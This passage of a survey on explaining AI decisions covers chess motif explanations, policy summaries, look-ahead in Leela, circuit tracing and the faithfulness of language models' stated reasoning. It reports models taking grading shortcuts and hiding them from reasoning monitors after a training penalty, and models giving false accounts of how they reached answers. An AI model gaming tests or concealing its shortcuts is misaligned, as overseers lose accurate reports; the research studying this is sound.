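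A motif's score is its share of correct answers in whichever of the three groups it does worst on. The average scores of eight language models over 100 starting positions ranged from 0.031 to 0.173. A typical motif that scored zero required only that each side had a queen and at least one rook.

Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, looks for motifs before it is given the position to be explained. A language model proposes a motif, and a program counts how often it is true in 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones. For example, the player to move is ahead in material in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. The program keeps motifs that are more common in winning positions and don't overlap too much with those it already has. To explain a move, it picks the motifs that best combine a strong general link to winning with a good fit to the example positions.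 Average scores rose to between 0.174 and 0.296. Anthropic's Fable 5 gained the most, rising from 0.031 to 0.296.

Each score reflects only the worst group, so 0.296 doesn't mean that a motif is right 30% of the time. A rule that tossed a coin for each position would average about 0.35, which is higher than the best result. Motifs can do worse than a coin because positions with the same starting point are so alike that a motif is often true of a whole group or of none of it, and one group at zero makes the whole score zero.

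Some other evidence suggests that higher scores are better. When Press and Golubev used sets of motifs to choose between continuations, the sets with higher scores agreed with Stockfish more often. They also showed pairs of explanations to 15 titled players, most of them FIDE Masters, without saying which method had produced each one. The players preferred BinProp's explanation in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no real preference. Two players who saw the same question agreed only 63% of the time. On questions where all the players agreed, they preferred BinProp's explanation 74.6% of the time, although the confidence interval for that figure also includes 50%.

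The test leaves out the cases in which a principal line explains least. Press and Golubev excluded forced checkmates and positions in the middle of an exchange of pieces, and they limited how much worse the weaker move could be. The escape square would therefore not qualify, because the alternative loses at once.

The paper also says that the score shows how well motifs separate good positions from bad ones, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". Stockfish compares numbers from its search and its evaluation network. It may never have calculated anything that corresponds to "the bishop is trapped", even if trapped bishops are common in the positions it rejected. This may not matter to a player who wants to improve, but a programmer who uses the motifs to work out why Stockfish misjudged a position could look in the wrong place.

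### Mistakes in chess commentary

Language models also write ordinary prose about chess moves, and much of it is wrong. Hebbar, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinations on the Board*, split commentary on 325 moves into small claims and had a language model check each claim with chess software. One comment on a queen move to e4 said that the queen was now in the centre, that it attacked the bishop on b4, and that it could get through along the e-file. The first claim was true, but the queen did not attack b4, and a pawn blocked the file.

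The six language models tested got between 10.0% and 55.5% of such claims wrong without access to chess software. Access to Stockfish and other tools cut GPT-5.4's error rate from 22.0% to 9.2% and made the model far better at recognising bad moves.

Accurate commentary can still leave out the important ideas behind a move. For 125 of the moves, Hebbar and colleagues had a list of the ideas that expert commentators had mentioned. Claude Opus 4.7 with the tools covered the most of these ideas, at 58.3%. GPT-5.4 covered about 44% with or without the tools, so having the facts did not help it identify the important ones. A comment gets no credit for a valid point that the experts left out.

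A language model that grades commentary by reading it can miss errors when the writing is fluent. An earlier test of this kind gave high relevance marks to a third of the comments in which at least half of the checkable claims were false. Hebbar and colleagues' checker also misses errors. Human players usually agreed when it rejected a claim, but they often found fault with claims it had accepted. The true error rates may therefore be higher than reported.

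### Judging an agent by its highlights

Someone who has to decide whether to trust a program may want to know how it behaves in general, not why it made one choice. Watching it for hours is impractical, so researchers select short clips. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose them by the importance of a situation s:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

HIGHLIGHTS measures a moment's importance by the difference between the total rewards the agent expects from its best and worst available actions, which is almost the same quantity VIPER uses to weight situations. The program runs the agent through 50 games and keeps the five most important moments, each with the steps around it. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, also avoids clips that resemble each other.

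Amir and Amir tested the clips with three agents that had learned to play Pac-Man for different lengths of time. Forty people watched clips of two agents at a time and chose the one they would want to play for them. They picked the better agent more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips or clips from the start of play. The opening clips were especially misleading when people compared the best agent with the worst, possibly because the best one took more risks early. In a second study, with 48 people, the more varied clips helped with the hardest comparison.

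People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In one comparison, they made better choices with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may think a short summary is enough because they don't know what it omits.

The packing problem shows how the importance formula can pick an uninformative moment. Suppose the only decision is whether to take A, and the program packs the rest of the bag as well as possible.

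| Weight limit (kg) | Best value with A | Best value without A | Importance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 to 9 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| 11 to 15 | 17 | 14 | 3 |
| 16 | 24 | 14 | 10 |

A summary with room for only one clip would show the 16 kg bag, where everything fits and the choice is obvious. A mistake there would be serious, but few people would expect the program to make it. The 10 kg bag, where the program does something surprising, would rank second, far behind.

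*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that such measures favour extreme situations in which an agent could do very badly. A viewer who sees five narrow escapes may conclude that the agent is reckless, even if hundreds of other hours were uneventful. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how often each situation occurs. They also warn that a poor agent may not rate a dangerous situation as important, in which case the summary would omit the clip that reveals its weakness.

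Clips can also hide differences between agents. According to *I Don't Think So* (2021), two agents of very different ability may produce similar highlights if they act alike in the situations both rate as important. The paper instead shows the moments when the two agents disagree, which helped people identify the better one.

Other methods use different criteria. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) selects clips by features such as how often a situation occurs, and reports that users sometimes could not tell which part of the behaviour a clip was meant to highlight. *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Altmann, Davignon and colleagues, 2025) changes the agent's starting position to produce varied runs that reveal hesitation. This can expose weaknesses that normal play would not, but because the agents had trained from a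 single starting position, the clips show possible rather than typical behaviour.

Viewers also have to generalise from what they see. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) considers two ways they might do this, by inferring the agent's goal or by assuming that it will act similarly in similar situations. Someone who sees Pac-Man turn away from a ghost could conclude that its goal is to survive or that it turns left at that corner. These conclusions lead to different predictions for the next maze.

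A written summary describes an agent's general behaviour, so the viewer doesn't have to infer it from examples. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) recorded 50 runs of an agent in a simple grid world, converted each observation and action into words, and had GPT-4 Turbo describe the agent's behaviour. Experts who had watched videos of the agents confirmed about 82% of the points in the summaries, counting partial matches as half. They all rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls".

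In a study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the written summary to HIGHLIGHTS clips, but their accuracy in matching a summary to a video of the right agent did not differ significantly between the two. One participant liked that the text explained why the agent turned at apparently random corners. Another believed the text had revealed the agent's code, including a strategy of always turning right at a wall. The language model had received only the agent's observations, actions and rewards, so any strategy in the text was a guess based on the agent's behaviour.

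### Evolutionary search

A genetic algorithm builds new candidates from the better old ones over many generations, so it has no tree of futures to summarise. Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* that researchers have made too little use of explanation methods for such algorithms. They suggest that explanations could show whether a solution solves the problem or exploits an error in how the problem was defined. They also recommend studying the fitness landscape, which describes how solution quality changes between similar candidates.

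The landscape matters because a history of the search can be accurate and still give the wrong impression. Suppose every candidate in the packing problem is A alone, and the algorithm changes one item at a time. Removing A leaves an empty bag, and adding B or C makes the load too heavy. To replace A with B and C, the algorithm would have to change all three items at once. It could therefore run for a thousand generations without finding an improvement, and a summary could truthfully report this. A reader would probably take the report as strong evidence that A is the best load, even though those generations provide no evidence about B and C together.

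## What if the search happens inside a neural network?

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that, like AlphaZero, combines a tree search with a neural network. The network passes a position through 15 layers of calculation and gives every legal move a probability. Without the search, the network can choose moves from these probabilities alone, and it still reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

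In this mode there is no search tree to summarise. The network might have learned to work out what follows from each move, or it might have learned thousands of rules of thumb, such as "a knight that attacks two pieces at once is usually well placed". Both methods could produce the same move. So anyone who claims that the network chose a move because it leads to checkmate first has to show that the network looks ahead.

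Researchers have three main ways to find out. Suppose a network has learned to pack the bag at different weight limits. At 10 kg, it correctly chooses B and C, which are worth 14 together, over A, which is worth 10.

- Probing trains a small, simple model to read a fact from the network's internal numbers, for example to recover the 14 before the network gives its answer.
- Activation patching copies some of the internal numbers from one run into another. If copying a few of them from an 11 kg run into a 10 kg run makes the network pack A and B, those numbers carried information about the limit.
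- Ablation removes part of the network, usually by setting it to zero. If the network then packs A at 10 kg but does as well as before at other limits, that part handled the exception.

A successful probe shows only that the information is there. Patching and ablation can show that the network uses it.

### Look-ahead in Leela

Leela's network has a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can guess where it might store a future move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) describe a puzzle in which White moves a knight to g6, a Black pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the numbers for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though the knight never goes to h4.

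They collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version does not. In each, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then patched Leela's internal numbers from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square of the player's second move had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. Among the remaining squares, excluding the first move's square and the altered one, the most influential in each puzzle had an average effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%.

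Ablation suggested a route by which this information moves between squares. The network's attention heads determine how much each square draws on every other square. In one head, a single number controls how much the square of the first move draws on the square of the player's second move. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting this number to zero was enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less. This did far more damage than zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together. A probe also identified the player's second move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe of a network with random weights.

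This is good evidence of look-ahead along one line of play, in difficult puzzles that Leela gets right. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, as a search would, and they do not know exactly how the look-ahead works.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined later moves in these lines. Probes could find the fifth move (counting both players' moves) less reliably than the third, and the seventh only weakly. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two lines that were about equally good. Patching a square from later in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, which suggests that it considers both.

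The mechanism varied considerably between positions. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and much less in other puzzles. Cruz could not say whether the network plans or has learned sophisticated pattern matching.

Mechanisms can also shift within one network. Maia-3, which imitates human chess players, takes a player's rating as one of its inputs. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) raised this rating from 700 to 2500 without changing anything else. For moves in which a knight attacks the king and queen together, the attention heads that mattered were an average of 0.88 layers deeper in the eight-layer network at the higher rating.

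### Finding the right move and playing another

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, so their study could not show what happens when Leela looks ahead correctly but plays the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked for such cases with the logit lens, a technique that passes the numbers from an intermediate layer straight to the network's output stage. This shows the move Leela would have played if the later layers had added nothing.

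In many puzzles, an intermediate layer picked the winning move but the final layer picked another. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. After filtering for difficulty as Jenner and colleagues had done, they had 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves in the winning line a probability above 50% once the earlier moves were on the board, so Leela could finish these lines even though it didn't choose the first move.

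The look-ahead itself seemed to work normally. The square of the player's second move was again unusually important, and a probe could identify that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Zeroing the same attention number again had a large effect in over a tenth of the puzzles. In one, where the player could force checkmate in two moves, it cut the probability of the winning move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead was supporting the right move, but not strongly enough for Leela to play it.

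Leela's network has a second output, which estimates each side's chances of winning. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was better for the position after the correct move than for the one after the move Leela chose. So the network could usually identify the better result. But it may not have made this comparison when it chose its move, because each estimate comes from running the network on a position one move later.

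A preference for safety may have overridden the winning move. In 87.3% of the puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues used Stockfish's hand-written measures of king safety and threats to score the moves that each layer favours, and found that the late layers shift towards safer play.

To test whether this shift was responsible, they added a fixed pattern to the network's internal numbers at layer 13, near the end. The pattern, which they calculated from ordinary positions, makes the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. With this change, Leela solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Random patterns had much less effect.

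The steering result supports the explanation but doesn't prove it for each puzzle. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change also let Leela solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, where there was no solution to override. Puzzles often reward aggressive moves, so making Leela more aggressive would help with many of them whatever had caused the mistake. The change also made Leela fail 129 puzzles that it had previously solved, although it newly solved 519.

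Sandmann and colleagues think it more likely that Leela misapplied a learned preference for safety that works in ordinary games than that its training taught it to play the wrong move. The network learns to match the number of visits that a tree search gives each move. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of the visits went to the correct move, so the training would have rewarded the solution.

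When Leela played a quiet move in one of these puzzles, it did look ahead, and probing, patching and ablation would all confirm that. But the look-ahead favoured a different move, so it would be wrong to say that Leela played the quiet move "because it looked ahead". Similarly, a packing network could calculate that B and C are worth 14 and then pack A because A goes into almost every other bag. To explain a particular choice, researchers need to know that the mechanism exists, which option it supported and whether the choice depended on it.

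### Planning in a Sokoban network

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a full explanation of a network that learned to play Sokoban by trial and error. In this game, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible.

The network's internal numbers form 96 grids, or channels, that match the squares of the board. The researchers inspected every channel and found that 59 of them store parts of a plan. In a "down" channel for boxes, for instance, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will go down. By reading the weights that connect these channels, they worked out how the plan develops:

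1. The network marks possible first steps around the boxes and possible last steps around the targets.
2. Certain weights extend each mark to the next square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

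Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. When they rewrote the box channels to point in a different direction, the network took the action they intended in 86.3% of cases. Removing the weights that make "down" and "right" compete left both routes active, as expected from the fourth step.

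Their most impressive test used the account to improve the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level.

The network's plans grow a few squares at a time, so the shorter of two routes usually connects first and suppresses the other. The path channels don't record length, although someone who sees the network take the shorter route would probably assume that it compares the two lengths, because it is given a small penalty for each step in training. The researchers used their knowledge of this mechanism to make the network take the longer route.

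The researchers describe the network as only partially reverse-engineered because they could not find a meaning for 21 of its channels. They found the same main mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately.

### Attribution graphs for language models

Language models have no board to show researchers where to look. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a method that instead searches for the important parts of a calculation and draws the connections between them. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how it works:

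1. Build a more readable replacement. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers train a substitute for the model's blocks of neurons. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive at any moment, and many correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas.
2. Correct the replacement for one prompt. Wherever its numbers differ from the original model's, an "error node" adds the difference. The attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, come unchanged from the original.
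3. Trace the influence. The influence of feature s on feature t is a × w, where a is how active s is and w is the strength of the connection between them. Adding up all the influences on t, including those of the error nodes, gives the total input to t.
4. Remove the parts that have little effect on the answer, and group similar features together.

The result is an attribution graph. Unlike a surrogate fitted only to a system's outputs, the replacement model has to reproduce what happens in each layer. But the error nodes guarantee that the corrected version gives the same output as the original on that prompt, so the matching output is not evidence that the two work the same way. Researchers have to test whether they do by changing features in the original model.

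*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes the best-known example, from a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

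Suppressing the "rabbit" features at that point changed the middle of the line to suit "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with the chosen word 70% of the time.

This is strong evidence that the model can choose a rhyme early and write towards it, but not that it always does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have lacked the right features. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) calls the Haiku study qualitative and proposes much simpler measures of planning, which it applies to rhymes and question answering.

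The published figures give a mixed picture of how much the graphs capture. All but the last come from Ameisen and colleagues.

| Question | Result |
| --- | --- |
| How often does the replacement alone predict the same next word as the original? | 50% of test prompts, for a small 18-layer model |
| How much of the influence on the answer traces back to the prompt through features, not error nodes? | 61% in one example graph |
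| How much of the input to the important parts of the graph comes from something other than error nodes? | 80% in the same graph |
| Does one feature's influence on another match the effect of switching the first one off? | Rank correlation of 0.72 |
| How often does a graph give the researchers satisfying insight? | About a quarter of the prompts they tried |

The 50% figure is for fairly hard prompts, because the test left out words that the original model predicted with over 80% confidence. Changing a feature had reasonably similar effects in the corrected replacement and the original model after one layer, but the differences grew over many layers.

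Making a graph smaller also makes it less complete. In one example, the completeness score fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. Most readers see even simpler diagrams. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting.

The graphs also don't explain the attention patterns, which they take as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that a feature marking the correct answer led the model to write "B". It did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct, because that depended on attention.

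Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025) made the method available for other models. A later joint review by researchers from five organisations, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, found that other groups had reproduced many of the original findings, but that error nodes often hid the important steps. Each graph also covers only a specific case, such as how a model adds 57 and 39, rather than how it adds any two numbers. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, while the graphs show something more like a table of remembered sums.

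Researchers have proposed including attention in the graphs and improving the replacement. In one experiment, reviewers trained a replacement for the older language model GPT-2 to match its outputs more closely. The match improved, but the share of influence that could be traced through features in the graphs fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. So a replacement that predicts the model's outputs better may explain a little less of how the model works.

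### What an explanation allows people to prove

Another way to judge an explanation is to use it in a proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They found that the networks attend far more to larger numbers and copy the one that gets the most attention.

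Without any explanation, a computer can prove a network's accuracy by trying all 16.8 million possible inputs. An explanation can shorten the proof by showing that one check covers many inputs. But wherever the explanation leaves something out, the proof has to assume the worst case, so a poor explanation gives a weak guarantee. Gross and colleagues therefore measure both the proof's length, in arithmetic operations, and its tightness, which is the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy. The table gives averages for the 151 networks.

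| Proof | Operations (roughly) | Guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Use the general structure of the network | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the full explanation, but combine worst cases that can't occur together | 2 million | 34.9% |

The packing problem involves a similar trade-off, because the short proof from prices gives a looser bound than checking every load.

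Both measures matter because trying every input gives a perfect guarantee without any understanding. According to the explanation, the network's attention depends only on the size of the numbers. Among proofs of the same type and length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for networks that came closer to fitting this description, which suggests that tightness can measure faithfulness. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the approach as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of mechanistic explanations found by other methods.

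The guarantee covers average accuracy, so it doesn't explain any single answer. These networks also had only one layer, and larger ones could be much harder to handle because small errors add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of a network separately, each simplification was nearly right. But the guarantee had to allow for the worst possible combination of the errors, which was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so it became useless. They suspect there is often no short, readable reason why such errors don't build up in practice.

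## Do a language model's stated reasons report how it chose?

Suppose a language model is asked to pack the same bag, which holds 10 kg. A weighs 6 kg and is worth 10, while B and C weigh 5 kg and are worth 7 each. The model will usually explain its choice, and might write, "A leaves no room for B or C, so it gives 10, while B and C give 14." The reasons a language model gives for its own answer are called a self-explanation. This argument is correct, but the model might have chosen B and C because it had seen the puzzle during training, or because a remark in the question hinted at them. The self-explanation would then be a false account of how the model chose, even though its reasoning about the puzzle is correct.

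When a language model describes another program's search, a checker can compare its description with the recorded search tree. The model's own choices leave no such record, so researchers mostly have to test its explanations of them indirectly.

### Before, after and in brief

A language model writes a word or part of a word at a time, and whatever it has written becomes part of the input for what comes next. Chain-of-thought prompting uses this by getting the model to write intermediate steps before its answer, either by showing it worked examples or by adding "Let's think step by step" (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*). Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write these steps without being asked to.

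Reasoning written before an answer can influence it, but the model still has access to the question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes to an answer, one through the written reasoning and one directly from the question. If the model takes the direct route, the reasoning may be sensible but have played no part in the choice. One test is whether the question helps predict the answer once the reasoning is known. If it doesn't, the reasoning contains all the relevant information. But an invented argument could also pass this test if it ended with "so the answer is B and C".

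Reasons that a model gives after answering cannot have caused the answer. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that a model produces these reasons in the same way as any other text, without access to the process behind its answer. They add that asking for an explanation can affect the answer, so the model may explain a different decision from the one it would otherwise have made.

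Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it had added 36 and 59. When asked, it described carrying the one, as taught in school, but the attribution graph showed that it had estimated the sum along one path and found the last digit along another.

Users of commercial reasoning models often see only a summary of the reasoning. According to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), a cheaper, less capable model typically writes it. For Claude models, the summary was about a fifth as long as the full reasoning. The study also examined 18 of Claude Opus's solutions to problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, and in nine of them the full reasoning stated the answer before deriving it. The model may have remembered the answer, or guessed it and then checked it, and a summary that gave only the derivation would hide this. One summary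 covered only the end of the reasoning, which was about formatting the answer, and contained no mathematics.

A summary can therefore misrepresent the written reasoning, or accurately summarise reasoning that does not reflect how the model chose.

### Does the model use what it writes?

Language models solve more hard problems when they write out the steps. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports that the open model DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 70.0% of a set of mathematics problems with written reasoning and 30.5% without it. For GLM-5.2, another open model, the figures were 89.9% and 21.4%. The models needed the extra writing to get most of their correct answers, but these results don't establish what each step contributed.

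On easier problems, a model's written steps may play no part in choosing its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research in which models kept writing long after they had reached an answer, and other research in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. The packing problem is so small that a capable model could choose B and C immediately and write out the comparison afterwards.

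Researchers can test whether a model uses its stated reasoning by editing that reasoning. Suppose they change "B and C give 14" to "B and C give 9" and let the model continue. If it now packs A, it was probably using that figure. If it still packs B and C, *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) would treat the text as weak evidence of how the model chose, although the model may have noticed the mistake. A changed answer can also mislead. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that removing a comma is sometimes enough to change a language model's output.

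Another test is to add a hint to the question, such as a remark that an expert would pack A. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning has left out a cause. Models often left out such hints in Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), as in earlier studies. But Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that such tests become less informative as models improve, because hints change stronger models' answers less often. If a hint doesn't change the answer, researchers can't test whether the reasoning reports its influence.

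*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a single score for a model can be misleading.

### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Training can make written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally penalised the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. A shortcut is a way to get a good grade without properly doing the task, such as writing a program that recognises the test cases. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

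Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who monitored the run by searching for those words would have concluded that shortcuts were becoming much rarer.

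In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere. At the end of that run, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts, so it remained useful for finding them. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

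### Can a reader recover the move?

If an explanation gives the real reasons for a chess move, a reader should be able to work out which move it is about. Parfenova (2026) tested this on 200 endgame puzzles in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* GPT-4.1-mini chose a move for each puzzle and explained it. Parfenova then removed explicit mentions of the move and gave the position and the rest of the explanation to a second model, the decoder, which had to name the move.

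When GPT-4.1-mini was also the decoder, it recovered its own move from 38–40% of the explanations, depending on their style, and the correct move from 6–9%. Two other decoders, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, recovered GPT-4.1-mini's move from 6–10%.

The explanations may have contributed little to the 38 to 40%, because a model that sees the same position twice may choose the same move both times. Parfenova used 50 of the puzzles to test how much the explanations helped the other two decoders. The table shows how often those decoders recovered GPT-4.1-mini's move.

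| What the decoder received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position only | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Position and masked explanation | 7.3% | 2.0% |
| Position and an explanation of another puzzle | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| Position and unmasked explanation | 68.0% | 73.7% |

The masked explanations added so little that the difference could be chance. Most of the useful information in the originals was the move itself.

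These were not the strongest models of 2026. Only about half of GPT-4.1-mini's moves were legal, so it may have had little real reasoning to report. The decoders were also weak, returning a readable move less than half the time when the explanation was masked. A stronger pair of models might do much better.

Chess vocabulary made explanations look better than the moves they supported. In pawn endings, GPT-4.1-mini recovered its move from 55% of the explanations that mentioned a typical idea for such positions and from 26% of the others, but the moves were correct in only 14% and 11% of cases, respectively. When another model ranked the legal moves, adding an irrelevant explanation from a different puzzle made the correct move 16 to 18 percentage points less likely to appear in its top three for two of the three styles.

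Parfenova treats recovery as indirect evidence of faithfulness, and the packing problem shows why. A reader could recover B and C from "I took the two lightest items" even if the model had compared values instead. "I took the most valuable load that fits" could be true, but the reader would still have to solve the problem to identify the load.

### Can a reader predict the next answer?

The best evidence for self-explanations comes from Mayne and colleagues, who tested whether these explanations help an observer predict a model's other answers. In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. The observer, another language model, then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The two patients come from real data and differ in at most two features, such as age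 and blood pressure.

The measure is a version of simulatability that allows for how much room there was to improve:

Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%, which means the explanation has removed a third of the errors. A gain of 0 means it didn't help, and a negative gain means it misled the observer.

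Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Averaged over five observers, the gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, depending on the model. In percentage points, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8. They reached the same conclusion using the reasoning the model wrote before its answer instead of the explanation it wrote for the user.

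So the explanations contain useful information about behaviour, but a high gain doesn't mean that they describe how the model chose. Suppose a model always packed the most valuable load that fits, and gave that as its explanation. An observer able to calculate which load that is could predict every choice, for a gain of 100%, even if the model had memorised the answers.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family (GPT-5 instead of Claude 4.5, for example) that had given the same answer. The second model had no access to the first one's computation, yet its explanations provided about nine-tenths of the gain. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Across the five model families, the gain was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger with a model's own explanations.

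Mayne and colleagues interpret this advantage as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. That would count against the claim that models have no access to their own processes, but the advantage could have another cause. A general tendency to treat age as very important could lead a model both to rely on age in its diagnoses and to mention age whenever it explains a diagnosis, including one it didn't make. Its explanations would then help predict its behaviour even if it had not observed its own processes.

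Explanations helped on average, but 5% to 15% of them, depending on the model, were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction with the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men. The average gain was only 6.0% on moral dilemmas of this kind, compared with 42.8% on diabetes.

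### Training models to mention what influenced them

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried to train two small open models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to give more faithful explanations. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether the model's answer changed. For example, a model might answer that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report "to be helpful", but switch to "to take credit" if the question says Jordan stayed late *secretly*. The explanation should mention the inserted text if it changed the answer and leave it out otherwise.

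The model earned a reward of 1 when its explanation got this right and 0 otherwise. Cheah and colleagues measured the result by calculating the correlation between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. A model that always or never mentions the insertion scores 0.

Training raised the correlation from near zero to as much as 0.664. If half the insertions changed the answer and both kinds of mistake were equally common, a model with this correlation would be right about 83% of the time. The improvement carried over to new sets of questions, where the correlation reached 0.691.

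Training on labelled examples taught the models to predict which insertions changed their answers, with a correlation above 0.66, but they still rarely disclosed those influences in their explanations. They learned to disclose them only when the reward depended on it.

The training didn't reliably improve disclosure of other kinds of influence. After training on random insertions, Llama3.1-8B became slightly better at disclosing the effect of a user's stated opinion, but Qwen3-8B did not. Training on opinions did not help either model disclose the effect of random insertions. This limitation is serious because nobody knows in advance everything that might influence a model in ordinary use.

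This reward depends on what changed the answer, whereas a model could avoid Google's accidental penalty by saying nothing. But the explanation only has to mention the word, not describe its effect correctly. A model that chose "to take credit" could still earn the reward by writing that "secretly" made Jordan seem modest.

### Reasoning that steers other models

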